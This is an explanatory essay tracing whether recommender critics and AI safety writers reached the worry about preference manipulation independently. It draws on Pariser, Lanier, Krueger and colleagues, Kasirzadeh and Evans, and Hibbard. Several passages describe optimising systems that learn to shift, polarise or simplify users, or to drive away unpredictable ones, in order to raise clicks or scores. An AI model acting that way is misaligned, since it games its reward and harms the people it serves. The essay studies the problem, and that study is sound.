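# Did recommender critics and AI safety writers discover preference manipulation independently?

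## The worry and what would count as finding it independently

A recommender system is software that selects which posts, videos, articles or products each user sees. Critics of social media and personalisation, and writers who study the risks of advanced AI, have given similar warnings that such systems may change what people want in order to make them easier to satisfy or predict. Whether the two groups reached these warnings separately, drew on the same material or learned from each other is a historical question, and the answer depends a good deal on how one defines the warning.

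### How engineers score a recommender

Large platforms usually build a feed in stages. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Recommender Systems 101* (2025) lists four. Moderation removes items that break the platform's rules, and candidate generation picks promising items from a pool that may contain billions. Ranking then scores each candidate on the value of showing it to this user now. Re-ranking adjusts the order, for instance to avoid a run of posts from one source.

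The worry concerns the score used to rank posts. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) traces posts through the code that X, formerly Twitter, released in 2025. For each of about 1,700 candidate posts, a model predicts the probability of 15 kinds of engagement, such as a like, a reply or a repost. The post's base score is a weighted sum of those predictions. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) writes the sum as S = Σ wₖpₖ, where pₖ is the predicted probability of engagement type k and wₖ is the weight X gives it. In 2023 a reply had a weight of 13.5, a repost 1.0 and a like 0.5, so a post with a 20% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply would have scored 0.10 + 0.135 = 0.235. X cut the reply weight to 5.0 in August 2026, which would lower the same post's score to 0.15.

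Platforms rank this way because it keeps people coming back. Cunningham (2023), in *Ranking by engagement*, reports that in experiments users with engagement-ranked feeds spend more time on a platform, and stay with it longer, than users with chronological ones. Writing in Lawfare, a group that includes Instagram staff rightly objects that recommenders also use survey answers, the freshness of a post and other signals. This only partly addresses the worry, because a user whose tastes have moved towards whatever the platform offers may well give it good survey answers too.

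A myopic recommender maximises only the reward from the user's next response. A long-horizon recommender also counts rewards from later steps, usually multiplying them by powers of a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 so that later rewards count less. It then maximises r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on, where each r is the reward at one step. Setting γ to zero gives the myopic case. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) described myopic systems as the tradition and long-horizon ones as a growing trend, typically using reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. The trend has continued. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026) defines the ideal goal at Pinterest as a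 discounted sum of whether the user returns. Because returns are rare and come late, the Pinterest team trains its models on earlier signals, including a discounted count of the saves, downloads and screenshots that follow a recommendation within the session. Pinterest now uses the method in its home feed, search and notifications.

### An invented example with 100 displays

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a news app will show one user 100 items, one at a time. The user clicks on mixed news 10% of the time. They click on outrage news 8% of the time at first, but after seeing 20 outrage items they acquire a taste for it and click 15% of the time from then on.

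A myopic recommender compares a 10% click rate for mixed news with 8% for outrage and shows mixed news. Mixed news doesn't change the user, so the recommender makes the same choice every time and gets 10 clicks over 100 displays. Only a long-horizon recommender gains by changing the user. If it shows outrage throughout, it gets 20 × 0.08 = 1.6 clicks from the first 20 displays. The user then clicks on outrage 15% of the time, so the next 80 displays get 80 × 0.15 = 12 clicks, for a total of 13.6. The recommender is 0.4 clicks behind after 20 displays and catches up over the next eight, so showing outrage gets more clicks whenever the horizon is longer than 28 displays. With a discount factor instead of a hard cut-off, outrage has the higher discounted total when γ is above roughly 0.94 per display.

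If the acquired taste had brought the click rate up to only 9%, the user would still have changed, but no system would have gained clicks from it. If outrage had started at 11%, a myopic recommender would have shown it from the first display and shifted the user by accident. That would be a preference shift without preference manipulation, because the later gain played no part in the choice. Carroll and colleagues found this accidental kind in a simulation, where their myopic system drove simulated users towards one region of taste, though less than their long-horizon system did. The long-horizon system also collected more engagement, 7.49 against 5.71 on their scale. They acknowledge that they set up the simulated users so that drift would increase engagement.

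The example also doesn't explain how a recommender could find the profitable route when the first 20 displays look like a mistake. One way is to learn from other users. *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2022) describes an imaginary music service on which fans of Band C listen far more than fans of Band A. With enough data on both groups, the system may start to recommend Band C to someone who has only ever played Band A. The paper also notes that if each recommendation shifts a person's preferences only slightly, the reward lies many steps away, and reinforcement learning works poorly with long delays.

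### Easier to satisfy, or easier to predict

Writers state the worry in two ways, which readers tend to confuse. The first is that the system makes users easier to satisfy. Carroll and colleagues give two reasons why some tastes would be more rewarding for the system than others: the platform may hold more content for them, or people with strong feelings about a subject may engage more than others do. The second is that the system makes users more predictable. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes a hypothetical recommender whose engineers grade it on how accurately it predicts clicks. Its grade rises if it gets better at predicting, but also if users change in ways that make them easier to predict. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022)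 puts the two versions in adjacent sentences and cites different people for each. For the predictability version it cites Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and the best-known AI safety writer to have written about recommenders.

A feed that must choose a handful of posts from 1,700 will often get more clicks from someone whose choices it can predict. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) suggests that a more emotional user may be easier to predict, which raises the click rate. In Carroll and colleagues' simulation, too, the tastes that produced more engagement were those where users chose less randomly.

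A change in a user can bring in more clicks without making the user easier to predict, as the 100-display example shows. Someone who always guesses "no click" is right 90% of the time about the original user and mixed news, but only 85% of the time about the changed user and outrage news. The change made the user slightly harder to predict, so a recommender graded on accuracy alone would not have been rewarded for causing it. Conversely, a user so tired of the app that they click on only 1% of anything is almost perfectly predictable but brings in almost no clicks. Krueger and colleagues add that a recommender could raise its accuracy by driving away the people it cannot predict, which would change the audience without needing to change anyone's preferences.

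A journalist or an advertiser could easily come up with the idea that feeds breed a taste for outrage because outrage gets clicks. The idea that a system might simplify people in order to predict them is more likely to occur to someone who has trained a prediction model. If recommender critics and AI safety writers both expressed this second idea in nearly the same words, that would be better evidence of contact between them than a similar match on the first idea.

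Some complaints resemble the worry but don't claim that a system gains by changing what people want. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, model a recommender that picks one video a day from 1,000 and knows both what a user enjoys and which tricks, such as cliffhangers, work on them. The user finishes the video about 77% of the time, against about 46% for a system that picks whatever the user would most enjoy, and is left worse off than if they had done something else. Yet the user's preferences stay fixed throughout. *Recommended Selves* (2026) surveys criticism of online manipulation as hidden influence and criticism of digital addiction. A text in either tradition can criticize platforms severely without suggesting that a system gains by changing preferences. An early use of the word "manipulation" is therefore weak evidence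 by itself that a writer had identified the worry.

Not every preference shift is harmful. Ashton and Franklin point out that people often welcome a new taste and would resent a system that protected them from it. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) therefore treats large or rapid shifts as the problem when they come mainly from the system, especially if they leave the person worse off.

### Four claims inside the worry

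The worry is a bundle of four claims, and a writer can hold some without the rest.

The *influence claim* is that what a recommender shows users changes what they want. The best recent evidence comes from *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026). They paid X users to use either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023, and 4,965 people finished. Among those who had been on the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm moved opinions on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations, a small effect. It did not detectably change partisanship or hostility between the parties. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on opinions, which agrees with an earlier study of Facebook and Instagram. The researchers suggest this is because people keep following the accounts they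 found through the algorithm. The experiment measured political opinions, so those follows are its only evidence about appetite for content. The influence claim is far older than recommenders. People said much the same about newspapers, advertising and television, so neither group needed the other to think of it.

The *payoff claim* is that some of those changes raise the system's measured score. In the example, this is the increase from 10% to 15%. It does not follow from the influence claim, as the 9% variant showed. Gauthier and colleagues found that the algorithmic feed raised engagement and shifted opinions, but their design does not show whether the people whose opinions shifted were more engaged because of the shift. Platform employees are the most likely to have evidence for this claim, since they can see which kinds of user click most. Outsiders can guess it from the experience of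 businesses that depend on habit.

The *incentive claim* is that a system which optimises its score and can detect those gains will learn to cause the changes. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* reduces the underlying incentive to two links, which restate the influence and payoff claims: the content influences the user's opinion, and the opinion influences the clicks. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) draw these links as a diagram with arrows from posts to opinion to clicks, and give a test for whether the system in a given diagram can raise its score through the user's opinion.

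Krueger and colleagues distinguish having an incentive from acting on it. An incentive is present if the behaviour would raise the learner's score, revealed if the learner would pick up the behaviour given enough capacity and training, and hidden if it would not. They tested this on a toy problem in which a program must guess two random numbers that average zero, so zero is the right guess for both. But a guess above 0.5 for one of them makes the other stop varying at the next step, so a bad guess now makes a later one easy. Programs trained with an ordinary learning method kept to zero. When the researchers added an outer loop that trained several copies and periodically replaced the worst with the best, the programs often learned to make the bad guess, because the outer loop selected for gains over time that the inner method did not take into account.

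This makes myopic recommenders less reassuring. Engineers who adjust a myopic system's weights and keep whichever version holds users longest are running an outer loop of their own. Krueger and colleagues did not study whether that loop is strong enough to favour versions that change users, and the question remains open. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) examines recommenders that plan ahead by design. In its simulation, a standard reinforcement learning program consistently polarised users with its early recommendations so that later ones would succeed more reliably. The program learned the 100-display strategy from reward alone, but the users were simulated, and the researchers had made their opinions movable.

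The incentive claim is the one that one would most expect AI safety writers to have made first, because it requires thinking of the user as part of the environment that an optimiser acts on. But anyone who knows some machine learning and already accepts the influence and payoff claims could easily infer it, so several people could reach it independently.

The last claim is the *platform claim*, that platforms now in use do this at scale, with political or social harm. It is the hardest to establish. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) found more toxic and polarising material in X's algorithmic feed than in its chronological one. This is evidence about what people see, but not about whether they come to want it. Source code does not settle the matter either. Bekavac and Mayer found that the 2025 release lacked the ranking models and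 the weights in actual use. Even a full set of weights would show what the system rewards, but not how it has affected anyone. Carroll and colleagues, who take the danger seriously, wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative influence on preferences occurs in practice. Most people who have asserted the platform claim had to rely on journalists, former employees or auditors for their facts, so it is the claim most likely to have reached both groups from the same source.

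### The two groups

Recommender critics are technologists, scholars, journalists and campaigners who object to personalisation and to feeds built around engagement. They include Eli Pariser, the campaigner who popularised the phrase "filter bubble" in 2011, and Cathy O'Neil, a mathematician whose 2016 book attacked the unaccountable use of scoring algorithms, though her targets went well beyond social media. They have no common theory, and some start from concerns about democracy, others from privacy, addiction or the business of advertising. They criticise the conduct of existing companies, and for many of them it makes little difference whether the software counts as AI.

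AI safety writers worry about advanced AI systems that pursue goals their designers did not intend. They tend to approach recommenders as a present-day case of this general problem. Gorman and Armstrong begin with superintelligence and then treat a video recommender as an AI with the wrong goal and limited power. Krueger and colleagues call the recommender's behaviour a specification problem, meaning that the score rewards a result however the system achieves it, although the designers had only one way in mind. Several of these writers worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, or at institutes devoted to catastrophic risk.

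Some people belong to both groups. *How Platform Recommenders Work* (Thorburn, Bengani and Stray, 2022) is a plain guide to feeds that opens with the critics' usual charges: radicalised Facebook users, eating-disorder videos on TikTok, and political bias on Twitter. The Center for Human-Compatible AI, the safety research centre that Russell leads at Berkeley, published it. Jonathan Stray also appears in the acknowledgements of Carroll and colleagues' paper and of Cunningham's note on social media ranking. Kasirzadeh and Evans list both "AI Safety" and "AI Ethics" among their keywords.

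All of these cases date from 2021 or later. This matters because someone who moved between the groups before either had written the worry down could have carried it across, while someone who moved afterwards may have been drawn in because the two subjects were already connected.

### Three possible histories and their traces

*Separate discovery* means that each group worked out a claim without the other's help or a shared text. A *common source* is a text, event or news story from which both groups took the same idea or fact. *Borrowing* means that one group took the claim from the other. These histories should leave different kinds of evidence, although each kind has weaknesses.

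Dates can rule out some explanations. A group can't have borrowed from a text that didn't yet exist, even in draft or conversation, and a common source must come before both of the texts that depend on it. If two groups start saying the same thing within months of a scandal, the scandal is the obvious candidate for a common source. Two groups can discover a claim separately in any order, but the case for separate discovery is strongest when each published the claim before it had much chance to read the other. Publication dates lag behind the work, however. Kasirzadeh and Evans posted their paper in 2021 and presented it at a conference in 2023, and Krueger and colleagues state in a footnote to their 2020 paper that the work began during an earlier stay at DeepMind.

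If one group borrowed from the other, the later text should cite the earlier one or reuse its phrases and examples. If both drew on a common source, both reference lists should lead back to it. If they discovered the idea separately, their lists should have little in common on the point at issue. But a citation shows only that an author knew of a work by the time of publication, since authors add references late and reviewers ask for more. Everitt and colleagues open their paper by citing O'Neil and Russell together, for the general difficulty of choosing an objective that produces safe and fair behaviour. This doesn't establish that their recommender example came from either. A missing citation is weak evidence too, because people pick up ideas from talks and dinners and rarely cite them.

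Evidence of contact between the two groups helps with that gap, because one could borrow from the other only if the idea had a way to reach it. A shared employer, workshop or funder would provide such a channel if it existed before the later text. Proof that two people met shows only that one could have learned from the other. Both groups could also have drawn on a common source without any contact. Establishing separate discovery would require showing that no channel existed, which is close to impossible for people in the same few cities and on the same websites. Usually the most one can say is that a search found none.

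Repeated errors are the most telling evidence of borrowing, as editors of old manuscripts know, because two people working separately may well write down the same truth but are unlikely to make the same odd mistake. Suppose a newspaper reports a survey of 300 adults as a survey of 3,000. If a critic and a safety writer both give 3,000, they both got the figure from the newspaper, directly or through somebody else. If the safety writer also turns the adults into teenagers, and the critic's later article has 3,000 teenagers, the critic very probably relied on the safety writer. A lack of shared errors doesn't show independence, though, because careful borrowers correct what they borrow.

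Each of the four claims can have a different origin. A safety writer might derive the incentive claim from reinforcement learning theory but take the platform claim from a newspaper, in which case only the incentive claim would have been found independently.

The answer affects how much credit AI safety work deserves for raising the problem. If critics of social media came up with the whole worry on their own, the public would have heard it anyway, and safety writers added at most precision or reach. Safety writers also deserve less credit if both groups drew on a common source, since many other people were reading the same news. If the critics took the incentive claim from safety writers, the safety writers deserve more credit for that claim, even if the rest of the worry was already circulating.

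## What recommender critics had written before the 2016 election

After Donald Trump won the US election in November 2016, AI safety writers and social media critics read the same news stories about what feeds had done to voters. The critics' earlier publications show how much of the worry they already had. The oldest date from about 1995, when few people had used a recommender.

### Agents that pick music and films

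In the mid-1990s many technologists had high hopes for "intelligent agents", programs that would learn a person's tastes and then find news, music or films for them. Nicholas Negroponte of the MIT Media Lab promoted them in his *Wired* column. Jaron Lanier, one of the creators of virtual reality, called the idea "both wrong and evil" in *Agents of Alienation*. The essay is undated, but it describes Bob, a Microsoft product released in 1995, as the agent of the moment.

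Lanier expected advertisers to bribe or hack the agents. He also expected an agent's "cartoon model" of someone's interests to reinforce itself, because the person would see only what the model selected. He was angriest that people would change to suit the software. He thought that people who hear a program is smart defer to it, begin to think of themselves as like it, and end up behaving only in ways its categories can represent. He thought he already saw this in owners of Apple's Newton handheld computer, who contorted their note-taking to make the device look clever.

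This is an early statement of the influence claim. Lanier also came close to the payoff claim in a passage about the Turing test, which rates a computer on whether a person can tell it from a human being. He pointed out that a computer's result could improve because the computer had become smarter or because the person had become "stupider", and that nobody could tell which from the test. Lanier did not apply his point to clicks, but a program that guesses what people will click on may likewise become more accurate because the people have become simpler. This is the predictability version of the worry. In *My Problem with Agents*, which he wrote for Wired soon afterwards, he warned that an agent may seem smart only because its user "has dumbed herself down" to fit its database.

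He made the point most generally in *Why the Deep Blues?*, written after IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. He says there that people are likely to adapt to fit the software's model of human behaviour. In one of his examples, credit scoring, some people borrow money they don't need so that a program will rate them well. This changes only their behaviour, since they still don't want the loan. But with agents, he thought users' tastes themselves would have to conform to the distinctions the software could express.

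In all three essays, users shape themselves. Lanier insisted that agents exist only in the user's imagination, which made it hard for him to suggest that a program might learn to change people. A program doesn't need a mind to learn which displays bring more clicks later, but Lanier was arguing with people who thought programs would soon have minds.

Douglas Rushkoff, a media theorist in New York, blamed business instead. In *Hello soul-suckers*, Rushkoff (1998) discussed Firefly, a service that asked people to rate films and suggested others. He warned that such an agent would come to know people's tastes better than they did, and that capitalism, working through technology, pulls people in whatever direction earns the most money. When he revised the column that August as *Will Software Agents Rob Us Of Our Identities*, he changed "direction" to "behavioural direction". The revised line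 is a commercial version of the payoff claim, but critics of advertising had made the same point for decades. Rushkoff's agent only learns the tastes its owner already has, and he doesn't connect the pull to the way it picks films.

Firefly sold software that Pattie Maes and her colleagues had developed at the MIT Media Lab. According to Elon University's collection of predictions, Maes told Wired in 1995 that agents were the only solution to the complexity of the online world and that better interfaces wouldn't be enough. She later debated Lanier on Wired's website and defended her work in an Edge interview from around 1997. She explained that the software has no information about restaurants or films. It finds people whose ratings resemble yours and recommends what they liked, a method called collaborative filtering. Maes enjoys eating brains and kidneys, and she wanted recommendations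 from other people who do. This partly answers Lanier, because users don't have to conform to a programmer's categories, but it doesn't address his point about deference.

Maes herself warned that an agent that picks someone's news gives them more of what they like, narrowing the selection until they read "just one type of story". She proposed changing the interface so that the agent would highlight articles in a complete newspaper instead of choosing them. She treated the narrowing as a design fault, and didn't suggest that the reader's tastes would change or that anyone would gain if they did. When the interviewer objected that real agents would belong to companies with things to sell, she answered with a proposed privacy standard, which would give users control of their data but would not affect what a company's agent maximises.

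### What a displayed rating does to the next one

None of these writers had experimental evidence about recommenders. The people who built the systems began to supply some in 2003. In *Is seeing believing?*, Cosley, Lam and colleagues (2003) asked people to re-rate films. When the screen showed no prediction, people gave much the same rating as before. When it showed a "prediction" one point above or below the old rating, the new ratings moved in that direction. However, users could tell when a system was manipulating its predictions.

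Those users were remembering films they had seen long before. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, in *Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects* (2011), tested people who had just watched something. In their first experiment, 206 people watched the same episode of a little-known sitcom and rated it out of 5. Some read beforehand that a recommender predicted they would give it 4.5, and others that it predicted 1.5. Ratings averaged 3.48 in the first group, 2.78 in the second, and 3.22 among people who saw no prediction. When the researchers described the recommender as an early test version, the averages were 3.08 and 2.83, a gap small enough to be due to chance.

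In the second experiment, 197 people saw predictions from a working recommender. Raising the displayed prediction by 1.5 points produced ratings 0.40 points above the recommender's actual prediction, and lowering it by 1.5 produced ratings 0.12 below. In the third experiment, 61 people rated jokes after seeing predictions that had been changed by up to 1.5 points in either direction. Each point of distortion moved ratings by about 0.35 points on average.

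These are changes in what people report, and the first experiment gives a reason to doubt that they go deeper. The figure had the same effect whether people saw it before the episode or after. A number that appears afterwards can't have affected how much anyone enjoyed the show, and Adomavicius and colleagues conclude that it probably acts when people are deciding on their answer. The experiments therefore support the influence claim less strongly than the title of the 2013 journal version suggests: *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?*

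These papers are better evidence for the payoff claim, at least for recommenders graded on accuracy. Adomavicius and colleagues note that biased ratings can "artificially improve" a system's measured accuracy, and credit the point to Cosley and colleagues. Suppose a recommender predicts 4 for a film that someone would otherwise rate 3, an error of 1 point. If seeing the 4 pulls their rating up to 3.35, the measured error falls to 0.65, although the prediction was no better.

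Even so, distorting the predictions would not improve the recommender's measured accuracy. With this kind of pull, the measured error is smallest when the recommender displays the rating the person would have given anyway. But the company has an incentive to display predictions, because doing so improves its accuracy figures. If its engineers test versions with and without displayed predictions and keep the one with the lower measured error, they will choose the version that influences people, and they may believe it is better at predicting people's tastes.

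### Pariser's "you loop"

Eli Pariser retells the quarrel over agents in the first chapter of *The Filter Bubble* (2011) and quotes Lanier's essay at length. Both Lanier and Rushkoff wrote praise for the book's cover. Pariser's best-known complaint, that personalisation encloses people in a world of agreeable information, was not new. A critical article in Reason found the same complaint in a piece Andrew Shapiro wrote for The Nation in 1995, and Pariser himself mentions an earlier book by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein.

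In his fourth chapter, Pariser makes a different complaint. He writes that personalisation usually works in three steps: find out what people like, give them content that fits, and then tune the fit. But media also shape people, so a service may end up "creating a good fit between you and your media by changing ... you". Pariser calls this the "you loop". Someone who clicks on a link about gardening then sees more about gardening, which puts it on their mind and makes them more likely to click on the next item. After a few clicks, they also start to explain their behaviour by deciding that they must love gardening.

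Here Pariser makes both the influence claim and the payoff claim, because he says that the person changes and then clicks more. His evidence for influence is a television experiment published in 1982, in which the political scientist Shanto Iyengar showed residents of New Haven doctored news programmes over six days. Among those who saw extra reports on pollution, pollution rose from fifth to second in a ranking of six national problems. The ranking measures how important people think a problem is, not whether they want more news about it. Pariser offers no data for the payoff claim, only the reasoning about gardening.

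Pariser uses an idea from Matt Cohler, an early Facebook employee, to explain how someone gets stuck in the loop. A blind hiker who looks for the highest peak in the Sierra Nevada by always stepping uphill will probably stop on a foothill. The foothill is a local maximum, a point higher than everything next to it but lower than the real summit. In Pariser's example, a Facebook user looks up an old girlfriend once out of curiosity. Facebook shows him more of her, he clicks because he's still mildly curious, and soon she fills his feed, although he'd be far more interested in other friends.

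Pariser also borrows the term "overfitting" from engineering, where it means treating an accident in limited data as a real pattern. For example, Netflix shows someone a romantic comedy, they like it, and the software begins to treat them as a lover of romantic comedies. Pariser calls overfitting and stereotyping synonyms. This stretches the term, since a stereotype can be accurate on average, as he admits, and still be unfair to an individual. But overfitting could start a loop from a single click, and priming could then make the wrong guess true.

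Two of his technical mistakes could help to trace his influence. To illustrate overfitting, he says that the series 1, 2, 3 might be a list of the prime numbers, but 1 isn't prime. He also told The Marginalian in May 2011 that Netflix used an algorithm called root mean squared error, which measures the distance between films. It is actually a score that measures how far predicted ratings are from the ratings users gave. If an AI safety writer had repeated either mistake, that would be good evidence that they had read him.

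Pariser told The Marginalian that the method made Netflix conservative, since it would sooner show a film you'd certainly rate 4 than one with equal chances of a 5 and a 1. His example doesn't quite work, because the risky film averages only 3 and any sensible recommender would prefer the other. But he had noticed that a system graded on accuracy may favour predictable films. He didn't make the closely related point that such a system may also favour predictable viewers, or make viewers more predictable.

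Pariser also describes deliberate shaping by marketers. Dean Eckles, a Stanford doctoral student who advised Facebook, had found that marketing became 30 to 40% more effective when it left out the styles of argument that put a particular person off. Pariser feared that companies would build "persuasion profiles" and use them to catch people at weak moments. Marketers would profit by exploiting weaknesses that people already have, without needing to change what they want.

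Pariser's book makes part of the platform claim. He says that nearly every major site already personalises what it shows and that this harms democracy. He bases this on anecdotes, such as one about two friends who searched for "BP" during the 2010 oil spill and got different results. He is more cautious about whether personalisation changes people, saying that its effect on identity is "still becoming clear" because most people still spent more time with broadcast media than with personalised feeds.

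People who learned about the you loop from his interviews would have heard a weaker idea. In January 2016 he told Fast Forward Labs (2016) about a Netflix customer who loves Italian neorealism but starts with two romantic comedies. The software builds an inaccurate profile of the customer, and later recommendations amplify the error. Here the customer's tastes stay the same and only the profile is wrong.

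### Facebook's experiment on mood

*Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) describes an experiment on influence that Facebook ran in January 2012. For a week, the company altered the feeds of 689,003 people. For some, it left out some of their friends' posts that contained positive words, and for others, some of those that contained negative words. Each affected post had between a 10% and a 90% chance of being left out, depending on the user. Comparison groups had posts left out at random.

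When people saw fewer positive posts, the share of positive words in what they wrote fell by 0.1 percentage points, or about one word in a thousand, and the share of negative words rose by 0.04 points. When people saw fewer negative posts, both shares moved in the opposite direction, by 0.06 to 0.07 points. These effects are tiny, and the experiment measured the words people chose that week, not whether they came to want different posts.

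In a less famous result, people whose feeds lost positive posts wrote only 96.7% as many words as the comparison group, while people whose feeds lost negative posts wrote 99.7% as many. Kramer and colleagues describe the study as one of many tests that Facebook ran to improve its ranking, in this case a test of whether emotional posts are more engaging. Facebook therefore had evidence by 2012 that the feed affected what people expressed and that emotional posts kept them writing. The payoff claim would also require evidence that people became more active because their mood had changed, and Kramer and colleagues don't report testing this.

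In this study the researchers did the shaping themselves, and the public argued largely about whether they should have asked users' permission first. Inder Verma, the journal's editor-in-chief, published a statement of concern about consent and the lack of an opt-out. A reader of that debate would have learned that Facebook could influence its users, but not that its ranking software might come to do so without instructions.

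### Tristan Harris and the designers

In 2013, while working at Google, Tristan Harris circulated a slide deck among his colleagues titled *A Call to Minimize Distraction & Respect Users' Attention*. He argued that a small number of designers at a few companies were deciding how millions of people spend their attention, and that these designers therefore had a duty to interrupt people less. Google made him a "design ethicist". In a 2014 talk in Brussels, he discussed how companies measure success, and praised the hospitality site Couchsurfing for measuring the good time that hosts and guests spent together and subtracting the time they spent on the website.

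Harris's fullest statement before the election was his May 2016 essay, *How Technology Hijacks People's Minds*. It compares a phone to a slot machine, because people keep checking it for unpredictable rewards. Autoplaying videos and endless feeds remove the points where people would otherwise stop. He also says that Facebook can keep a new profile photo high in friends' feeds for longer, so that more of them like or comment on it and its owner keeps coming back to look.

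In Harris's account, designers do most of the shaping, and it clearly raises a score, because companies measure the time people spend. A person who has acquired the habit of checking a phone wants something they didn't want before, so his essay makes the influence and payoff claims about habits. It also makes the platform claim, more firmly than Pariser had. Harris writes little about tastes in content, and he treats ranking algorithms as tools that designers use on purpose. He allows that some slot machines arise by accident and gives email as an example, but nobody optimises email as a whole, so his example of an unintended effect doesn't involve an optimiser. His campaign against the attention economy, which reached a much larger public, came after the election.

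### Did any of them describe an incentive to change people?

Some of these critics had already described systems that change people. Lanier's whole subject was people changing, and in *The Filter Bubble* the changed reader clicks more, which benefits the system. Shapiro and Maes, and Pariser when he explained the you loop in 2016, complained only about feeds that narrow what people see or waste their time. The case for the originality of AI safety work is much stronger if it rests on the incentive claim, that software optimising a score will learn to cause such changes.

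The best evidence that recommender critics had already identified an incentive to change people is the fourth chapter of Pariser's *The Filter Bubble*. It describes a program that tunes the fit between people and content, and people who change as it does so. The incentive claim follows if the program keeps doing whatever improves the fit, but Pariser didn't add that step. He presents the change as something that services may "end up" causing, and his remedies are meant to correct a mistake. He wants more randomness, and he wants Netflix to test its picture of the romantic-comedy fan by offering them *Blade Runner*. This would help if the software were stuck with a wrong guess. If it were improving the fit by changing people, random trials would help it find the changes that work best.

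Cohler's hiker also illustrates a different problem from the one in the incentive claim. In the invented news app, software that never accepted a loss, like a hiker who never steps downhill, would keep showing mixed news permanently. Pariser worried that software would be too short-sighted to find what people would like best, whereas preference manipulation requires software that can anticipate, or at least learn about, gains that come after an early loss.

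Harris comes closer in one respect, because designers who keep whichever version of a product holds people longest are running an outer loop like Krueger and colleagues', which might select for changes in users that nobody planned. But Harris mostly wrote about designers who knew which weakness they were exploiting, so he didn't need to explain how a system might find one by itself.

The closest match in wording is Rushkoff's praise on the cover of Pariser's book, which describes "programs whose very purpose" is to narrow what people see and "increase the predictability of our responses". Rushkoff, who did not train prediction models professionally, expressed this worry about predictability nine years before Krueger and colleagues' paper. His single sentence gives no mechanism, and "purpose" suggests that somebody intended the result. Still, anyone who picked up the book could read the basic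 idea that feeds make people more predictable, so its appearance in a later AI safety text is weak evidence of separate discovery unless the text also explains why a learning system would make people more predictable.

The critics may have had a good reason to omit the incentive claim. Pariser was describing myopic software, which predicted what someone would click on or rate highly next. It could gain from changing people only by accident, which is close to what he said.

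## What AI safety writers had written before they turned to recommenders

Pariser and the other critics were describing software that optimized only for the next click. In the same years, AI safety writers were studying the opposite extreme, an imaginary agent that plans far into the future and predicts the results of its actions well. Such an agent would not reject a strategy just because it loses clicks at first. By 2012 Bill Hibbard, an emeritus scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, had argued in work that wasn't about feeds that this kind of agent would gain by changing the people it was meant to please.

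### Hibbard's agent

In *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors*, Hibbard set out to design a very powerful AI that would serve human values. At each step the agent acts, observes what happens and gets a score between 0 and 1. Like a long-horizon recommender, it chooses the action with the highest expected discounted total score. To predict what will happen, it uses the program that best explains everything observed so far, with a preference for short programs, as its model of the world. The model includes people, since they are part of the world.

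The hard part is deciding what the score should measure. Hibbard accepted the conclusion of a survey of psychology that people can't accurately write down their own values. He pointed to machine translation, where programs that learned from large samples of real language had done better than rules written by linguists, and proposed that a machine should learn values from observation too. But learning human values requires a powerful AI, which isn't safe until it has learned them. He therefore split the job between two agents. The first only watches and builds the model, learning from conversations that many weaker programs each hold with a single person. The second then acts in the world and uses the finished model to compute its score.

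The second agent scores a possible future by asking the simulated version of each person to rate their recent experience in that future from 0 to 1, then averaging the answers. This method is flawed, as Hibbard saw, because the person giving the rating lives in the future they are rating, and the agent's actions help determine what that person is like. He wrote that the agent "will be motivated to modify the utility functions" of the people it serves (their values, expressed as a number for each outcome) to make those functions easier to maximise.

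His remedy was for the agent to show an interactive picture of the future to a simulation of the person as they are now, and for that simulation to rate it. The agent then gains nothing by changing what people will value later, because those later values don't count toward the score.

### The two scoring rules with two people

Hibbard rejected a rule that scores a possible future by the average rating everyone would give it, judging by the values they would hold if it came about. The rule he adopted uses the average rating they would give it judging by the values they hold now.

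In an invented example, Ann loves opera and Ben loves football. The AI could build an opera house and a stadium, leaving their tastes unchanged. Ann would rate that future 0.7 and Ben 0.6. Or it could persuade them both to love jigsaw puzzles above all else and then supply the puzzles, which are cheap. Once persuaded, each would rate their life at 0.95, but judging by their current tastes, Ann would rate this future 0.3 and Ben 0.2.

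| Who rates the future | Opera house and stadium | Jigsaws |
|---|---|---|
| People as they would be then | (0.7 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.65 | (0.95 + 0.95) / 2 = 0.95 |
| People as they are now | (0.7 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.65 | (0.3 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.25 |

With future ratings, the agent converts them to jigsaws. With present ratings, it builds the opera house and the stadium.

This is the incentive claim, in the version where the system makes people easier to satisfy. Hibbard assumed that a powerful AI could change people's values (the influence claim) and that some values are easier to satisfy than others (the payoff claim). The incentive claim then follows almost by definition, because his agent always finds the action with the highest expected total. In Krueger and colleagues' terms, he showed that an incentive is present, but he gave no reason to think that a learning program of ordinary ability would discover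 it. He later acknowledged that nobody could run his agent in practice.

The rule Hibbard rejected is close to how platforms measure their own success, though. Clicks, return visits and survey answers all come from users after any effect the feed has had on them. Anyone who had read Hibbard's page and knew how a long-horizon recommender works could easily have applied his argument to one.

His score also counts only the people who exist when the agent starts, so the agent can't gain by creating new people who are easier to please. Krueger and colleagues' recommender might gain in a similar way by changing its audience, driving away users it can't predict.

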